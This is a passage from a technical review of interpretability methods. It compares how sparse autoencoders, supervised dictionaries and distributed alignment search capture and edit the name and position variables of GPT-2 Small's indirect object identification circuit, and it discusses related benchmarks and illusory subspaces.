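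Another weakness of sufficiency scores is that they depend on how much the chosen heads matter. Ablating the three name movers lowers the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads compensate. A dictionary for those three heads that always returned the same average would therefore score about 0.95 without representing any names. Makelov and colleagues reduce this problem by intervening on the name movers and their backups together. The necessity score does compare against mean ablation, but it becomes unreliable when ablation has little effect, because its denominator is then small.

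### Where they intervene

The tests cover six cross-sections of the circuit, at the token positions where the circuit uses them.

| Cross-section | Position | What it transmits |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads | S2 | where the repeated name first appeared (mainly Pos) |
| Values of S-inhibition heads | S2 | S and Pos, before these heads move them |
| Outputs of S-inhibition heads | END | S and Pos, on their way to the name movers |
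| Queries of name movers and backups | END | S and Pos, plus IO in head 10.0 |
| Queries and keys of name movers and backups | END for queries, the first two names for keys | the signal to avoid a name, and the names and places it has to match |
| Outputs of name movers and backups | END | IO |

None of the six includes the previous-token heads or the negative name movers.

Makelov and colleagues take the average $\bar a$ over IOI prompts because this erases what is specific to each prompt while keeping the model fairly close to its ordinary inputs. The average keeps the grammar and general content that all the prompts share, including the fact that some name occurs twice. The scores therefore measure whether a dictionary captures which name is repeated and where, and a dictionary could score well without a feature for repetition itself.

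### Training on the task or on general text

Makelov and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each query, key, value or output that they tested. Their main task SAEs are of the standard ("vanilla") type. Each has 1,024 features for a 64-dimensional activation and was trained on 20,000 IOI prompts. Every 500 passes through the data, they reset features that had stopped activating. They tried four strengths of the sparsity penalty. For nearly all sites, the SAE they selected uses fewer than 25 features per prompt and recovers the logit difference to within 20%, measured against mean ablation at that site alone. A few sites have poor reconstructions.

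Makelov and colleagues trained their full-distribution SAEs on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. Each SAE has 8,192 features and was trained on 250 million activations. Most SAEs use between 2 and 12 features at a time. They discarded every feature that was active less than once per million activations, which removed between 20% and 90% of the dictionary and left the worst-affected SAEs with only about 800 usable features. On general text, most SAEs recovered between 40% and 90% of the predictive performance that mean ablation destroys.

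The supervised dictionary and the vanilla task SAEs do well on both sufficiency and necessity, but the full-distribution SAEs do not. Makelov and colleagues suggest that IOI prompts are a better training set for the IOI task. This is plausible because each name appears in the IO role dozens of times in a task SAE's training data. The same name rarely has that role in web text, so a feature for it reduces training loss only slightly.

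The two kinds of SAE also differed in how they were tuned. Makelov and colleagues chose the penalty and stopping point of each task SAE partly by how much of the logit difference it recovered, which is almost the sufficiency test itself. This made success on the test likely, but not guaranteed, because they tuned one site at a time and the test covers a whole group of heads. For the full-distribution SAEs, they instead adjusted settings when general measures of sparsity or reconstruction were poor. They also trained fewer of these because of the compute required, and they say that more tuning might improve their SAEs considerably. The full-distribution SAEs' poor scores are therefore good evidence against those particular SAEs, but weaker evidence against general text as training data.

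### Whole-layer SAEs give a mixed verdict

Kissane and colleagues also trained their whole-layer SAEs on OpenWebText, with 24,576 features per SAE (49,152 in layers 5 and 7) for a 768-dimensional activation. They replaced one layer's output at a time with its reconstruction and measured the logit difference on IOI prompts. They also measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after the replacement, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The logit difference compares only two names, so if a reconstruction lowered both names' logits equally, it would stay the same even if another word became the model's prediction.

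The table compares their results on IOI with those on general text. Each percentage is the share of predictive performance recovered relative to zero ablation.

| Layer | IOI circuit heads in it | Recovered on general text | Logit difference on IOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | duplicate-token | 99% | clear drop |
| 1 | none | 78% | about unchanged |
| 2 | previous-token | 90% | about unchanged |
| 3 | duplicate-token | 84% | about unchanged |
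| 4 | previous-token | 88% | about unchanged |
| 5 | induction | 85% | about unchanged |
| 6 | induction | 82% | about unchanged |
| 7 | S-inhibition | 83% | clear drop |
| 8 | S-inhibition | 76% | clear drop |
| 9 | name movers, backups | 83% | rise |
| 10 | name mover, backups, negative | 85% | rise |
| 11 | backups, negative | 89% | rise |

Success on general text appears to be a poor guide to success on the IOI task. Layer 0 has the best score on general text but still loses part of the IOI signal. Layer 1 has one of the worst scores and passes, though this means little because the circuit has no heads there. Makelov and colleagues similarly noticed that their full-distribution SAEs with fewer active features generally did better on IOI tests, even when they recovered less on general text.

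The KL divergence was relatively high in the last three layers, so the rise in logit difference there should not be read as a success, even though it would give a sufficiency score above 1. Kissane and colleagues conclude that the reconstructions are probably breaking something. They suspect that these SAEs lack features for the negative name movers, which lower the right name's logit, so losing their signal would increase that name's lead. They did not test this, and it fits layers 10 and 11 better than layer 9, which has no negative name movers.

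Kissane and colleagues then replaced several layers in the same run, grouped by the heads they contain. The reconstructions were good enough for the layers with previous-token heads (2 and 4) and induction heads (5 and 6), but not for layers 7 and 8 or layers 9 to 11. Layer 0 again had a large error. As a result, they could not trace the whole IOI circuit through SAE features. They guess that the middle layers need a few general features, such as one for any repeated token, while the late layers need a separate feature for each name. There would be many of these name features, each of them rare, so an SAE trained on general text would have trouble learning them.

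### Why the verdicts differ

The two groups agree more than their summaries suggest. Both found that SAEs trained on general text do badly on the S-inhibition heads and name movers. They appear to disagree about the induction heads, but may not, because Makelov and colleagues group those heads with the duplicate-token heads, two of which are in layer 0. Kissane and colleagues' SAE also fails in that layer, so a low score for the combined group doesn't necessarily mean that the induction heads are reconstructed badly.

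If the difference at the induction heads is real, it could come from training on a whole layer. Three of the circuit's four induction heads are in layer 5. A whole-layer SAE can use one feature to represent a signal that these heads write together, whereas separate SAEs have to learn it three times, and their errors may add up. But replacing a whole layer also replaces the output of heads outside the circuit, which can introduce other errors. Using separate SAEs can't fully explain the bad scores, because Makelov and colleagues' task SAEs are also separate and do well on the same groups of heads.

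The number of sites replaced at once probably matters less. Replacing a single layer is a mild test, but Kissane and colleagues' SAEs for layers 5 and 6 also passed when used together. There, they computed each reconstruction from the already altered run, so errors in layer 5 could carry over into layer 6. Makelov and colleagues' test is easier to pass in this respect, because they define their replacements from the clean activations and, as they note, a later replacement can overwrite the effect of an earlier one.

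Training quality is a more plausible explanation. Kissane and colleagues report training on hundreds of millions to billions of activations, compared with 250 million for Makelov and colleagues' SAEs, which also lost many features. More features alone don't seem to be enough, since layers 5 and 7 have dictionaries of the same size and only layer 5 passes. Separating these explanations would require training single-head and whole-layer SAEs on the same data and running the same tests on both, which neither group did.

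The ablation baseline changes the scores on general text a great deal. Both groups compute the share of performance recovered as

$$1 - \frac{L_{SAE} - L_{clean}}{L_{ablated} - L_{clean}},$$

where $L$ is the model's average loss when predicting the next token. Suppose that the loss is 3.0 in the clean model, 3.1 with the SAE, 3.2 with mean ablation and 3.5 with zero ablation. The same SAE then recovers 80% relative to zero ablation, but only 50% relative to mean ablation. A useless dictionary that always returned the average would score 60% by the first measure and 0% by the second. So Kissane and colleagues' 76% to 99% can't be compared with Makelov and colleagues' 40% to 90%.

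Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zero ablation may be too harsh a baseline, but say they used it to match earlier work. They also warn against using it to compare different places in a model. Setting the whole residual stream to zero does far more damage than removing one attention layer, so an SAE for the residual stream can get a higher percentage even though it increases the loss more. They recommend also reporting the raw losses.

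On IOI, though, the baseline can't explain the different verdicts. The sufficiency score doesn't use a baseline, and Kissane and colleagues base their finding for the middle layers on a comparison with the clean logit difference. They also show mean ablation, but they use Wang and colleagues' average over three-name prompts, so their ablation differs from the one Makelov and colleagues use.

### What a high score leaves open

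In an earlier version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues describe a low score as a sign that the dictionary fundamentally fails for the task, and warn that the test measures the dictionary only as a whole. The test doesn't require interpreting any feature, which makes it hard to bias but also limits what a high score can show.

A dictionary with one vector for each combination of IO, S and Pos, for example, would pass the test almost perfectly. A dictionary can also pass without any learning. If it consists of the 64 coordinate axes of a head's activation space and their 64 opposites, every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most 64 of its vectors. Both scores are then 1, and the features are just the raw coordinates of the activation.

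For this reason, the scores are hard to interpret without the number of active features. The supervised dictionary passes with three vectors at a time, which is a much stronger result than passing with the 25 or so allowed to the vanilla task SAEs in a 64-dimensional space. In further runs with vanilla and gated SAEs, Makelov and colleagues found that the lightest sparsity penalty recovered close to 100% of the logit difference but left about 20 to 30 features active, while the heaviest reduced the number to 3 or 4. The vanilla task SAEs carry the circuit's signal well, but they are markedly worse than the supervised dictionary for changing one variable at a time.

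## Can the features change one variable at a time?

Exchanging one vector in the supervised dictionary turns an activation for Mary into one for Anna and leaves S and Pos unchanged. The sparse control test by Makelov and colleagues measures how closely an SAE can match such an edit. SAE features are unlabeled, and several might represent "Mary", each in different sentences, so the test runs a separate search for each prompt to find the features to exchange.

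### From a source prompt to a target prompt

The test starts with two prompts that differ in one variable. The source might be the usual sentence about Mary and John, and the target the same sentence with Anna in Mary's place. Running the model on both gives two activations at the same place in the circuit, $a_s$ and $a_t$, which the SAE reconstructs as

$$\hat a_s = b_{dec} + \sum_{i \in F_s} \alpha_i d_i, \qquad \hat a_t = b_{dec} + \sum_{i \in F_t} \beta_i d_i.$$

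Here $F_s$ and $F_t$ are the sets of features active on the source and the target, and $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ are their strengths. An edit removes some features $R$ from the source activation and adds some features $A$ from the target, at the strengths they have there. The aim is to get as close as possible to the target activation with at most $k$ features:

$$\min_{R \subset F_s,\; A \subset F_t,\; |R \cup A| \le k} \Big\| a_s - \sum_{i \in R} \alpha_i d_i + \sum_{i \in A} \beta_i d_i - a_t \Big\|_2.$$

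With $k = 2$, an edit can remove one feature and add another, as a supervised edit does. Both kinds of edit start from the real activation. Makelov and colleagues tried starting from the reconstructions instead and got worse results.

Finding the best set of features exactly is an NP-hard problem, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in general. Makelov and colleagues use a greedy algorithm, which builds the edit one change at a time, always choosing the change that helps most. Such an algorithm can miss the best edit. Suppose the activation has to move by (2, 2), and the available changes are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1.5, 1.5). The greedy algorithm chooses (1.5, 1.5), which reduces the distance to the target from 2.83 to 0.71. Any second change would then increase the distance, although (2, 0) and (0, 2) together would have reached the target exactly.

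A low score could therefore be partly due to the algorithm. This would be easy to check for small edits. If three features are active in each prompt, there are six possible changes and only 15 pairs of changes. With 25 active features in each prompt, there are 1,225 pairs, and a computer could still try all of them.

Distance is also only a proxy for the edit's intended effect. Two edits equally far from the target can have different effects, because later layers may be sensitive to the error in one but not the other. Makelov and colleagues call their formulation a heuristic, which they chose because it is intuitive and takes little compute. They suggest matching the logit difference as an alternative.

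### Comparing the predictions

To score the edits, Makelov and colleagues patch the edited activations into all the heads of a cross-section and record the model's most likely next token. They then do the same with the true target activations. Edit accuracy is the share of cases in which the two tokens match. This is fairer than comparing the first token with the model's answer to the target prompt, because even the true activations at one cross-section may not be enough to produce that answer.

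Makelov and colleagues compute all the edits from unaltered runs and insert them together. In the first version of their paper, they explain that editing the heads one after another caused problems in the name movers. Head 10.0 reads what heads 9.6 and 9.9 write, so editing those two already changes its activation, and making the same edit again in head 10.0 may be wrong.

The known circuit predicts what the true target activations should do, which depends on the variable and the place.

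| Variable changed | Where | Expected effect of the true target activations |
|---|---|---|
| IO | outputs of name movers and backups | the model predicts the new name |
| S or Pos | outputs of duplicate-token and induction heads; values or outputs of S-inhibition heads | the signal to avoid the repeated name fails, and the logit difference falls |
| S or Pos | queries and keys of name movers and backups together | little change, because the altered queries still match the altered keys |

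Makelov and colleagues had no clear expectation for IO in the queries and keys, because Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit doesn't fully describe IO's role there.

An edit that does nothing scores well when patching in the true activations leaves the prediction unchanged. For S, the unedited model already agreed with most of the true patches, so a good edit could score only slightly better than a useless one. This makes sense because Pos carries more of the signal that steers the name movers, and Pos stays intact when only S changes. The comparison at $k = 2$ therefore covers only IO and Pos. For these variables, the supervised edits agreed with the true patches more than 80% of the time at every cross-section.

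An edit could still have side effects even when the next-token predictions agree. Makelov and colleagues therefore also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict IO, S or Pos from an activation, and ran them on the edited activations. After a change from Mary to Anna, the IO probe should give Anna, while the other two should still give John and the original position. After supervised edits, the probes were mostly right about both the changed and the unchanged variables. However, a probe only detects that information is present, so probing can't replace comparing predictions.

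The SAE edits have an advantage over the supervised edits. The algorithm can use the target activation to choose different features for each prompt, whereas the supervised dictionary exchanges the same two vectors whenever it changes Mary to Anna. Someone controlling a model in practice would usually not have the target activation, and if they did, they would hardly need the SAE. A good score is therefore evidence that the dictionary separates the variables, but weaker evidence that anyone could use the SAE to steer the model on new text.

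### Why the size of an edit matters

Limiting the number of features is not enough to make an edit precise. The dictionary with one feature for each combination of IO, S and Pos needs only one feature per prompt. To change Mary to Anna, the algorithm removes the feature for "Mary, John, IO first" and adds the one for "Anna, John, IO first". This changes only two features and gets almost exactly to the target, so the edit accuracy would be nearly perfect. But the edit also removes the information about John and the position, then restores it. The same kind of edit would work just as well between two prompts with nothing in common, so its success is not evidence that the dictionary separates the variables.

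Makelov and colleagues therefore measure how much of the reconstruction an edit removes. They give each active feature a weight,

$$w_i = \frac{(f_i d_i) \cdot (\hat a - b_{dec})}{\|\hat a - b_{dec}\|_2^2},$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's strength. The weight is the feature's share of the reconstruction after subtracting the constant term, measured along the reconstruction's own direction. The weights of all the active features add up to one.

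Suppose that the reconstruction without its constant term is (3, 4), made up of the features (3, 0) and (0, 4). Its squared length is 25, so the weights are

$$w_1 = \frac{3 \cdot 3 + 0 \cdot 4}{25} = 0.36, \qquad w_2 = \frac{0 \cdot 3 + 4 \cdot 4}{25} = 0.64.$$

An edit that removes the first feature has size 0.36, and one that removes both has size 1. In the dictionary with one feature per combination, every edit has size 1.

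When features are not at right angles, a weight can be negative or greater than one. For example, the vector (3, 4) is the sum of (5, 4) and (−2, 0), whose weights are 1.24 and −0.24. Such weights would be hard to interpret as shares, but they are rarely large in practice. Makelov and colleagues found that 31% of the weights in their task SAEs were negative, and these averaged only −0.002. In the supervised dictionaries, 10% were negative, averaging −0.037.

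A large edit isn't necessarily a bad one. If an activation carries mostly the IO name, changing the name has to replace most of it. In the earlier example with two coordinates, the activation (3, 1) was the mean (2, 0) plus (1, 0) for Mary and (0, 1) for first position. The two vectors have a weight of 0.5 each, so even the ideal change of name removes half of what the dictionary adds to the mean. The fair comparison is therefore with the supervised edit. In some of their results, Makelov and colleagues rescale the size to

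$$\frac{w_{SAE} - w_{sup}}{1 - w_{sup}},$$

which is 0 when the SAE edit removes as much as the supervised one and 1 when it removes everything. An SAE edit that removed 0.8 in this example would score 0.6.

The measure counts only the features that an edit removes. The optimisation problem allows edits that only add features, so an edit could change an activation a lot and still have a size of zero. This may not matter much on average, because the added features had about the same total weight as the removed ones.

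### Choosing features freely or by their labels

Makelov and colleagues choose the features in two ways. In the first, called interpretation-agnostic editing, the greedy algorithm may use any active feature, whatever it stands for. A dictionary can then do well even if people can't interpret its features, or if it divides up the names in an unexpected way, as several alternative decompositions would.

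Interpretation-aware editing uses only features that match the variable being changed. Makelov and colleagues give each feature an F1 score for "IO is Mary", which combines precision (of the prompts where the feature is active, the share where Mary is the IO name) and recall (of the prompts where Mary is the IO name, the share where the feature is active). They rank the features for every name this way. To change Mary to Anna, they remove the $k/2$ highest-ranked active features for Mary and add the $k/2$ highest-ranked ones for Anna.

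The ranking for Mary is the same in every prompt, so this test is harder to pass. Unlike the other test, it checks whether the label a person would give a feature correctly predicts the effect of changing that feature. A feature could be active in exactly the right prompts and still have little influence on the output. But a failure here is less serious for the dictionary, since the features might match other concepts, or several features might together represent one name.

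### Results for indirect object identification

When one feature is removed and another added, the result depends strongly on the type of SAE. Vanilla task SAEs do markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. When both accuracy and size count, gated SAEs come close to it, and top-K SAEs come closer still. The match is better when the algorithm can choose any feature than when it has to follow the labels. The top-K SAEs had three active features per activation, the same number as the supervised dictionary, so their success can't be due to having more active features.

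For the vanilla SAEs, raising $k$ to 4 or 6 helped only slightly. If their only problem were that they split each variable into two or three features, a few more exchanges should have solved it, so splitting is evidently not their only problem.

Full-distribution SAEs did even worse. Makelov and colleagues tested only vanilla ones, which often needed at least 32 changes, and sometimes more, before an edit had a clear effect. The successful edits also removed far more weight than the supervised edits did, in some cases nearly all of it.

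These numbers suggest that the SAEs have another problem besides separating the variables. If most of them have as few active features on IOI prompts as on general text, a source and a target together have at most about 24 active features, so an edit with 32 changes could replace the whole reconstruction. If such an edit still fails, the reconstructions lack the necessary information, which fits the same SAEs' poor sufficiency scores. The test can't measure how well a dictionary separates variables that it doesn't represent.

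Makelov and colleagues also trained task SAEs with decoder vectors frozen at their random starting values, to test whether the learned features contribute anything. Training could still adjust when each feature was active and how strongly, but not its direction. These SAEs controlled the model much less well than ordinary task SAEs, so the learned directions matter for control. This result is useful because Korznikov and colleagues found hardly any difference between partly random and fully trained SAEs on another test of causal editing. The two experiments used different models and different ways of freezing the SAE, so their results don't contradict each other, but the sparse control test at least appears to distinguish partly random SAEs from fully trained ones.

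The control result is less favorable to the full-distribution SAEs. In the first version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues report that these SAEs performed about as well as the task SAEs with random directions. So on this task, features learned from general text offered no more control than random vectors whose strengths had been fitted to IOI prompts.

### How the verdict changed

In the first version, published in May 2024, Makelov and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that both task and full-distribution SAEs gave less control than the supervised dictionary. Their vanilla task SAEs could change Pos and, to a small extent, IO, but they needed more features than the supervised edits and removed more weight. The edits did not replace the reconstructions entirely. Changes to S seemed to fail in the queries of the name movers, one of the few places where the test could measure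 them.

The team had picked these SAEs for their sparsity and reconstructions, not for control. In June 2024, the first author, Aleksandar Makelov, searched more thoroughly, adding gated SAEs and improving the training, including by restarting inactive features twice and raising the learning rate gradually after each restart. For each place and SAE type, he now chose from 56 candidates (four sparsity penalties, each at 14 points during training) the SAE whose edits came closest to the target activations.

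With these changes, gated SAEs nearly matched the supervised edits while exchanging only two features, although they removed somewhat more weight. Vanilla SAEs were still clearly less accurate. Makelov did not test which of the changes caused the improvement.

The new selection rule probably mattered, since the number of active features predicted the success of edits among the candidates better than the recovered logit difference did. This is to be expected because the weights add up to one, so a feature carries on average 4% of the reconstruction when 25 are active and a third when three are active. With 25 active, exchanging one feature usually can't change a variable that accounts for half of an activation. Even six changes would replace only three of the 25 features, which may be why a higher $k$ had helped the vanilla SAEs so little.

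Choosing SAEs by how close their edits come to the target is nearly the same as choosing them by the test itself. The gated SAEs' results therefore show what such an SAE can achieve, but not what someone who trained one without knowing the test would get. Top-K SAEs, which Makelov added later that month, largely avoid this objection because he fixed the number of active features at three everywhere and used only the final SAE from each training run. The top-K SAEs still beat the gated ones in most comparisons; the exception was edits of IO restricted to labelled features.

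Makelov took the number three from the supervised dictionary, though. A researcher studying a task whose circuit is unknown would have to guess the number or try several.

In the final version, published at ICLR 2025, Makelov and colleagues describe gated and top-K SAEs as competitive with supervised features for control. This change in verdict is well founded for SAEs trained on the task, but it doesn't extend to SAEs trained on general text, because the published control results for these on IOI still come only from vanilla SAEs. That limits its practical importance, since people normally want one SAE that works on any text.

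### Two further tasks

The final version adds two smaller experiments. One uses the greater-than task, in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1714 to the year 17" and should make the second year later than the first. Other researchers had already found a circuit for this task. Makelov and colleagues edited the starting year, within the range 1701 to 1720, in the outputs of seven of the circuit's heads. Two of these, 5.5 and 6.9, are also induction heads in the IOI circuit.

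Exchanging as few as two features made the model's prediction match that of the true patch in 90% of cases, compared with 38% without an edit, which closed about 84% of the gap to perfect agreement. The SAEs were vanilla task SAEs, the type that did badly on IOI.

The greater-than task is easier in one important respect, because its prompts differ only in the year and in a noun such as "war", which has no obvious bearing on the answer. An edit could disturb everything except the year and still lead to the right prediction. Makelov and colleagues report no edit sizes for this task either, so the result shows that a few features can change the year, but not how precisely they do it. IOI may be harder because a single activation has to carry several variables that matter, which would also explain why the same type of SAE performed so differently on the two tasks.

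The other experiment, called the "both" task, involves two variables, the animal and the sport that a child in a story loves. It uses the small model trained on children's stories, which has four layers and 33 million parameters. The prompt ends with "really loved both", and the model can continue by induction with either the animal or the sport, because "really loved" came before each of them in the story. The experiment tests whether an edit can change one variable without changing the other.

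Makelov and colleagues used 1,000 prompts with 25 names, six kinds of animal and nine sports. They counted the model as right about the animal if the correct one had the highest logit of the six, and scored sports the same way. The model was right about the animal in 75.9% of cases and about the sport in 85.5%. They then made their edits at the word "both", in the residual stream of the last layer.

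| Animal or sport inserted | Method | Right about the inserted value | Effect on the other variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | true activation | 77.1% | at most 1 to 2 points |
| Sport | true activation | 85.6% | at most 1 to 2 points |
| Animal | supervised edit | 73% | right about the sport in 82.8% |

The supervised edit of the animal thus did nearly as well as the true activation, and Makelov and colleagues report similar results for the sport. They also tested top-K SAEs trained on the same stories as the model, with 8,192 or 16,384 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. Changing 2, 4, 6 or 8 of these features was not enough to reproduce the supervised edit's effect on the intended variable, though it left the other variable almost unchanged.

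This failure involves the type of SAE that did best on IOI, so a better architecture alone is apparently not enough to give precise control with a few features. Training on general text may be the reason, as it seemed to be for IOI, but this experiment also differs from the IOI one in other ways. The residual stream holds the summed output of all the layers, not just one head's, and editing eight features can replace only a small part of a reconstruction that uses 32 or 64. Top-K SAEs trained on general text and tested on the IOI heads would make a cleaner comparison.

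### The choice of variables

All these edits are open to the objection that people chose the variables. In the control test, the variables define the target prompt and so determine which edits count as changing one thing. Makelov and colleagues warn that this could mean judging the features by an unsuitable standard. The sufficiency and necessity tests don't have this weakness, because they use only the reconstructions.

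The coupled dictionary, in which each vector represents a name and its position, shows how this could happen. To change Pos, an edit has to remove both active vectors, the one for Mary in first place and the one for John in second, and add two others. That takes four changes instead of two and replaces the whole reconstruction. The test would count this as a failure to isolate position, although position is a separate variable only in the experimenters' description of the prompt.

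Makelov and colleagues give two reasons for using IO, S and Pos: people will want to control concepts they understand, and these variables fit the model's own computation, as the success of the supervised edits confirms. Because the features to edit can be chosen freely, the test doesn't require an SAE to have one feature per value.

The reply works well for IOI, where the coupled dictionary mostly imitated the independent one. A low score there is good evidence that an SAE has missed a simple way of changing the model's behaviour. Comparing SAEs with other methods for finding the same variables, such as training a subspace for each, can show how much control is available, but the comparison still depends on the same choice of variables.

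## Other baselines for the same variables

A method trained directly on the effects of edits might set a higher standard than the supervised dictionary. Other baselines remove part of an SAE, such as its learned directions, to test whether the scores fall.

### Training a subspace to carry one variable

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS starts with a causal model, a small algorithm with named variables, proposed as a description of what the network does. The causal model predicts how the output should change if one variable took its value from a different prompt. DAS then searches for a subspace of an activation where swapping values between the two prompts has that effect.

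Let $h_b$ be the activation on the prompt being edited and $h_c$ the activation on the other prompt, called the counterfactual. If the $k$ columns of $V$ are at right angles to each other and have length one, the edited activation is

$$h_{edited} = h_b + V V^\top (h_c - h_b).$$

The patched activation matches the counterfactual activation inside the subspace and the original activation outside it. Gradient descent adjusts $V$, with the network's weights frozen, to make the network's output agree with the causal model as closely as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

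In the earlier two-coordinate example, Mary in first place gave (3, 1) and Anna in second place gave (1, −1). Swapping along the direction (1, 0) turns the first activation into (1, 1), which is Anna in first place. Swapping along (0, 1) instead gives (3, −1), which is Mary in second place. If only the name should change under the causal model, training favours (1, 0).

Conditional means use the prompts' labels but not the model's output, while DAS uses the output as its training signal. DAS also learns one subspace for all names rather than a separate vector for each, so it can in principle swap in a name that was absent from training. However, every DAS edit needs a counterfactual activation to copy from. An SAE learns its features without labels or model outputs, and someone has to choose the relevant features afterwards.

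*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes that DAS also needs a manual search for the size of the subspace, and proposes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns the size during training.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classes DAS among the methods that propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. A successful search doesn't guarantee that the proposed variable is basic. In *Finding Alignments*, DAS found a perfect match for lexical entailment, the relation between words such as "dog" and "animal", but the representation could be split into parts for the individual words. A subspace that behaves like Pos could likewise consist of parts with other meanings.

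### The benchmark's scores for IOI

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability methods, uses DAS on two of the IOI variables, S and Pos, in the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had found both signals in these heads but had not tried to separate them within the outputs.

Their causal model repeats Wang and colleagues' regression on new prompts. It predicts the logit difference as

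$$0.048 + 2.005\, s_{pos} + 0.768\, s_{tok},$$

with the signals coded 1 or −1 as before. Without an edit the prediction is 2.82. Reversing S should lower it to 1.29, reversing Pos to −1.19, and reversing both to −2.73. The score is the mean squared error between these predictions and the logit differences that the edited model produces.

| Method | Error for Pos | Error for S |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
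| Mask over raw coordinates | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Mask over principal components | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

The two masked methods use the causal model as supervision to learn which coordinates to swap, but they don't learn the directions themselves. Principal components are the directions along which the activations vary most. For the last row, Mueller and colleagues tried every subset of the four heads and assigned Pos to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6, and S to head 8.10.

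DAS has the lowest error on both variables, though its lead for Pos is tiny. Mueller and colleagues did not search the settings of any method exhaustively, so a gap of 0.02 could easily disappear. They also gave DAS 32 dimensions for each variable, while the supervised dictionary changes Pos along a single line.

The absolute sizes of the errors are harder to interpret because real logit differences vary from prompt to prompt, while the causal model predicts the same few numbers for all of them. Even a perfect edit would therefore have some error. An edit that did nothing is a useful comparison. When Pos should reverse, the prediction changes by 4.01, so doing nothing would give a squared error of about 16, and an error of 2.2 is a clear success. When S should reverse, the prediction changes by only 1.54, so doing nothing would give an error of about 2.4, which is in the same range as the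 edits' errors for S. Those errors are good evidence that the edits leave Pos alone, since swapping heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 together to change S gives an error of 10.2, but they are weak evidence that the edits change S.

### Where the benchmark tested SAEs

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than raw coordinates for locating known variables. They tested public SAEs for the residual streams of two larger models, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, on multiple-choice questions, two-digit addition and facts about cities. They tested no SAEs on IOI and none for attention outputs, so their finding doesn't cover either.

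On those tasks the score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output that the causal model predicts. For the answer to simple multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2, DAS averaged 95% over the layers, masked raw coordinates 84% and masked SAE features 73%. For the continent of a city, the figures were 75%, 66% and 64%. Every method nearly failed on addition in Gemma-2, so those results are weak evidence about SAEs.

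Swapping SAE features leaves the original prompt's reconstruction error in place, so any part of a variable that the SAE failed to reconstruct keeps its old value. This limits how well an SAE can score here. A low score may therefore reflect information missing from the reconstruction, as in the control tests of full-distribution SAEs on IOI.

Mueller and colleagues consider their result consistent with AxBench, a model-steering benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple baselines. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) partly rebuts the AxBench result. It reports that SAEs perform nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, when a supervised procedure selects and labels their features.

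Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report on a public competition that used the same benchmark. Only one team entered methods for locating variables, and none of its entries covered IOI, so the gap for IOI remains. The team added non-linear functions to DAS and raised the average score for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, and ask for more controls.

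### When a trained subspace works for the wrong reason

Plain DAS is linear, but it can go wrong in a related way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a trained subspace can change the output through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

The problem requires two directions in the same activation, one disconnected and one dormant. The value along the disconnected direction differs between the two prompts but doesn't affect anything later in the model. The dormant direction would affect the output if its value changed, but that value is the same on both prompts. Swapping along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Swapping along their sum transfers part of the difference in the disconnected direction into the dormant one.

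Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so the output is $x$. The first coordinate is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. For $x = 1$ the activation is (1, 0, 1), and for $x = 5$ it is (5, 0, 5). Replacing the component of (1, 0, 1) along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt 2$ with that of (5, 0, 5) gives (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for $x = 5$, even though the edit didn't change the coordinate that carries the signal.

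For IOI, Makelov and colleagues trained a single direction for Pos in the hidden activations of the layer 8 MLP at the final token. This layer lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, but Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from it. Its hidden activation has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation have no effect on the rest of the model. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues trained another direction right after that layer in the residual stream, which the position signal has to pass through.

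To test for the problem, they removed the part of the trained direction that can't affect later computation and swapped along what was left. If the model uses the trained direction, this swap should still work. They also swapped the whole activation, which includes the trained direction. In the residual stream, every direction can affect at least one later component, so there they removed the part that doesn't affect the queries of the three name movers.

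| What they swapped | Share of the logit difference removed | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, trained direction without the unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction without the unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

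(A value above 100% means that the model favours the wrong name on average, and a negative value that the swap helped the right one.)

In the test, the MLP direction loses most of its effect, while the residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect. The residual stream direction also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names. DAS can therefore find a faithful direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and further checking what the direction does.

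Further tests ruled out some simpler explanations for the MLP result. The test prompts used different names and templates from the training prompts, so the direction had not merely fitted particular names. Subspaces with 100 dimensions behaved similarly. DAS even found a direction with a stronger effect when the MLP's weights were replaced with random ones.

### The reply

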